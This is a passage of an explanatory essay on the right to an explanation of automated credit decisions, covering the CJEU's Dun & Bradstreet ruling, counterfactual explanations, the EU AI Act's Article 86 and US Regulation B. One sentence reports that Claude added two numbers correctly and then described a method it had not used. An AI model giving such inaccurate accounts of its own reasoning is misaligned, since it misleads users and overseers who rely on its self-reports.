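Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, an Austrian federal court ruled that this information did not let her understand how the score had come about. The company told her nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court.

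That court saw clear signs that the company's information was wrong. The score sent to CK showed very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be trusted with €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who thought she needed at least:

- the personal data used as factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor
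- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could test whether the formula she had received was the one in use. Kroll and his co-authors raised the same problem about published source code. The list would have exposed other people's data.

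### What the company owes

The CJEU started from the word "meaningful" instead of adopting the expert's list. The word varies between the law's official translations. The Dutch version asks for useful information, the Romanian for relevant information and the Spanish for significant information, while the English and German words can also mean that the information is easy to understand. The judges decided that these meanings complement one another. They then looked at the purpose of the right, which is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. People cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

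The CJEU derived from this a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. Legal scholars had disagreed about whether the GDPR contained such a right, because the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, and two colleagues had argued in 2017 that it did not.

The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, even if the calculation is complicated. She must be able to understand which of her data it used. A complex formula does not meet this duty, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company doesn't have to disclose the full algorithm. The Digital Services Act similarly requires platforms to set out their main parameters in plain language.

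The judges suggested that the Vienna court could, for example, find it sufficient for Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. They also said that if the two assessments really conflict, CK is entitled to see the credit profile that the phone company relied on, and Dun & Bradstreet must explain why that profile differs from the score it sent her.

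A separate part of Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data, so that they can check it for mistakes. The loan applicant from the first section would need this right as well as the right to an explanation, because the copy would show her that the bank had recorded a missed payment but not how that record had affected its decision.

Under this ruling, a formula is useful only if the applicant can read it, so the company has to write an explanation that even someone who has never seen an equation can understand.

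### Who may see the secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country cannot settle this in advance, because the data protection authority or a court must weigh the interests in each case. A company that claims a trade secret, or says the information contains other people's data, must give the information to that authority or court, which decides whether the person gets all of it or only part.

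The judges in Eric Loomis's case ruled on COMPAS without seeing its formula. Under the CJEU's procedure, the authority or court would at least see the material, though CK might still receive only a summary and have to trust the body that had checked it. The Vienna court had worried that a company could give false information if nobody checked it. The procedure largely addresses that worry, provided that somebody compares the company's explanation with the calculation behind it.

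The procedure works best when the secret score is simple. A judge with the bank's formula and an applicant's data can recalculate such a score in a minute, but would need an expert's help to run and check a neural network.

### One refusal, three counterfactuals

An explanation of how different data would have changed a decision is called a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made the best-known case for them in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They argued that people want to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and that a company can help with all three without describing its model's inner workings. Their method looks for the smallest change to a person's data that would have produced the other decision.

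An applicant for the bank's loan has an income of 2,000 a month, one missed payment and four years at her address. Her score is 2 + 3 − 4 + 2 = 3, which is below the cut-off of 5, so the bank refuses her. To compare changes in money, payments and years, the method divides each change by how much that input typically varies between applicants. In this example, the typical variation is 2,000 for income, half a payment for missed payments and five years for time at the address.

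| Change to her data | New score | Size of the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income of 3,334 instead of 2,000 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Eight years at her address instead of four | 5 | 0.8 |
| No missed payment | 7 | 2 |

The first change is the smallest, so the bank would write that she would have got the loan with an income of 3,334. But if the missed payment is a recording error, she most needs to know about the third change, which the method ranks last. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, partly because the company can't know which one will be useful. Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner with the error on his COMPAS form, needed only one, his score with that answer corrected. Northpointe could have calculated it and told him the result without revealing any weights.

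Counterfactuals can still reveal a secret model if it is simple. The first two rows of the table are points on the boundary between approval and refusal. Anyone who knows that the score is linear needs only one more such point, from an applicant with a different number of missed payments, to work out all three weights relative to the cut-off. Two customers could do this by comparing letters. Counterfactuals would reveal much less about a complicated model, so a company with a readable score has more reason to claim a trade secret than one with an inscrutable network.

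### Whether the explanation describes what happened

Rudin's paper, cited in the first section, makes a well-known objection to explaining black box models after the fact. Many such explanations come from a second, simpler model fitted to imitate the first. She argues that the second model cannot be completely faithful, because then it would be equivalent to the original and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it misrepresents the original's decision for one person in ten.

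Suppose the bank refuses people with its neural network and explains the refusals with its old formula, which gives the same decision for 90% of applicants. The formula would have approved some of the others, so it can't explain why the network refused them. Even when the two agree, it may be for different reasons, as when Claude added 36 and 59 correctly and then described a method it had not used. CK seems to have received a particularly bad explanation of this kind, since the calculation described to her gave the opposite result from the one that led to her being refused the contract.

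A counterfactual avoids this objection. The bank can enter an income of 3,334 into the network, leave her other data alone and see whether it approves the loan. The answer is exact, and the test needs only query access, so it works even if nobody understands the model. But the bank has to keep the version that refused her, because a test on a retrained network would apply to a different model.

The applicant also learns very little from the letter. With the formula, a higher income always helps, but a network might approve her at 3,334 and refuse her at 3,600, and she could not tell this from the letter. More counterfactuals would help, but they would still only list inputs and outputs.

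So it isn't obvious that a counterfactual describes the procedure "actually applied". The judges allowed the Vienna court to accept one as transparent and intelligible enough, which suggests they did not want an account of the computation itself. On that reading, a company can meet the duty for an inscrutable model by saying which data it used, that it had trained a network to predict missed payments from past customers' records, and what changes would have altered the result. This information can be true and useful to someone who wants to contest a refusal.

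The requirement to explain "principles" is harder to meet. If an applicant asks why her address counts against her, a bank that uses a formula can say how much it counts and whether the same rule applies to everyone, while a bank that uses a network may only be able to say that the address helped the network match past records. Rudin would tell the second bank to use a readable model. The CJEU did not require one, but having one would make the duty much easier to meet, especially if a judge asks to see the calculation.

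### The AI Act's second right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. It covers significant decisions that a company bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The company that uses the system, which in CK's case would have been the phone company, must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right applies even when a human makes the final decision, which the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions do not cover.

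A deployer that uses the system as a sealed component needs information from its supplier to do this. The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to write instructions that let deployers interpret the output and to keep technical documentation for the authorities, but the person who was refused gets neither document.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, according to Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments also simplify documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

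Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendments did not change its date, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It is probably of little use for now, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. Even after those rules take effect, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use on that date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private company that keeps its present credit score unchanged could therefore avoid Article 86 for years, and a customer in CK's position would have to rely on the GDPR.

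The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Developers must write documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act excuses them from both kinds of documentation if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. This exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as a systemic risk.

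Olmo 3 appears to meet these conditions, but so could a model whose developer publishes the weights and keeps the training data private. The relief makes some sense for companies that build on the model, since they can test it. A customer refused a loan gains nothing from downloadable weights, but under the Act, a bank that used an open model to score applicants would still have a high-risk system, with all the duties that come with it once they take effect.

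### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, has required American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the law, requires the lender to state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. This applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. Telling her that she did not reach the minimum score is not enough.

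The official commentary on Regulation B says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, which is close to the CJEU's wording. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. One method in the commentary compares her points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. For the applicant who scored 3, with invented averages that add up to the cut-off of 5 once the constant of 2 is included, it works like this:

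| Factor | Her points | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Missed payments | −4 | −3 | 1 |
| Years at address | 2 | 1.5 | None |

The lender would name income first and missed payments second. The applicant would learn about the missed payment, which the smallest counterfactual left out, but not that an income of 3,334 would have been enough. The method depends on each factor having its own points. A neural network has no such points, so a lender using one has to estimate how much each input contributed, which again raises Rudin's question about fidelity.

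In a circular on such models, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if a complex algorithm prevents them from identifying those reasons accurately. In its press release, the CFPB concluded that lenders therefore may not use such algorithms. In a second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it added that lenders may not just tick a reason on the agency's sample form if that reason doesn't accurately describe why they refused.

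The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the law and the regulation. But the withdrawal removed the agency's clear statement that complexity is no excuse, and the agency has also said it will reduce its enforcement to what the law requires.

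Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the agency issued a new Circular 2026-03 in May 2026 with much the same message. This trade column appears to be the only report of the new circular. Its number and content are so close to those of Circular 2022-03 that Liput may have confused the two. A lender should find the original circular before relying on it.

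The agency did change Regulation B in April 2026. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list the duty to state reasons among the main changes. The new rule does remove liability for disparate impact, where a neutral policy has worse effects on a protected group. The agency's examiners will still review the risks of lenders' models, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures*. Outsiders can often measure unequal effects without reading a model, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. Under the revised regulation, however, using a neutral factor that stands in for race or sex counts as discrimination only if the lender intended the factor to do so, and a log of inputs and outputs is much weaker evidence of intent than of unequal effects.
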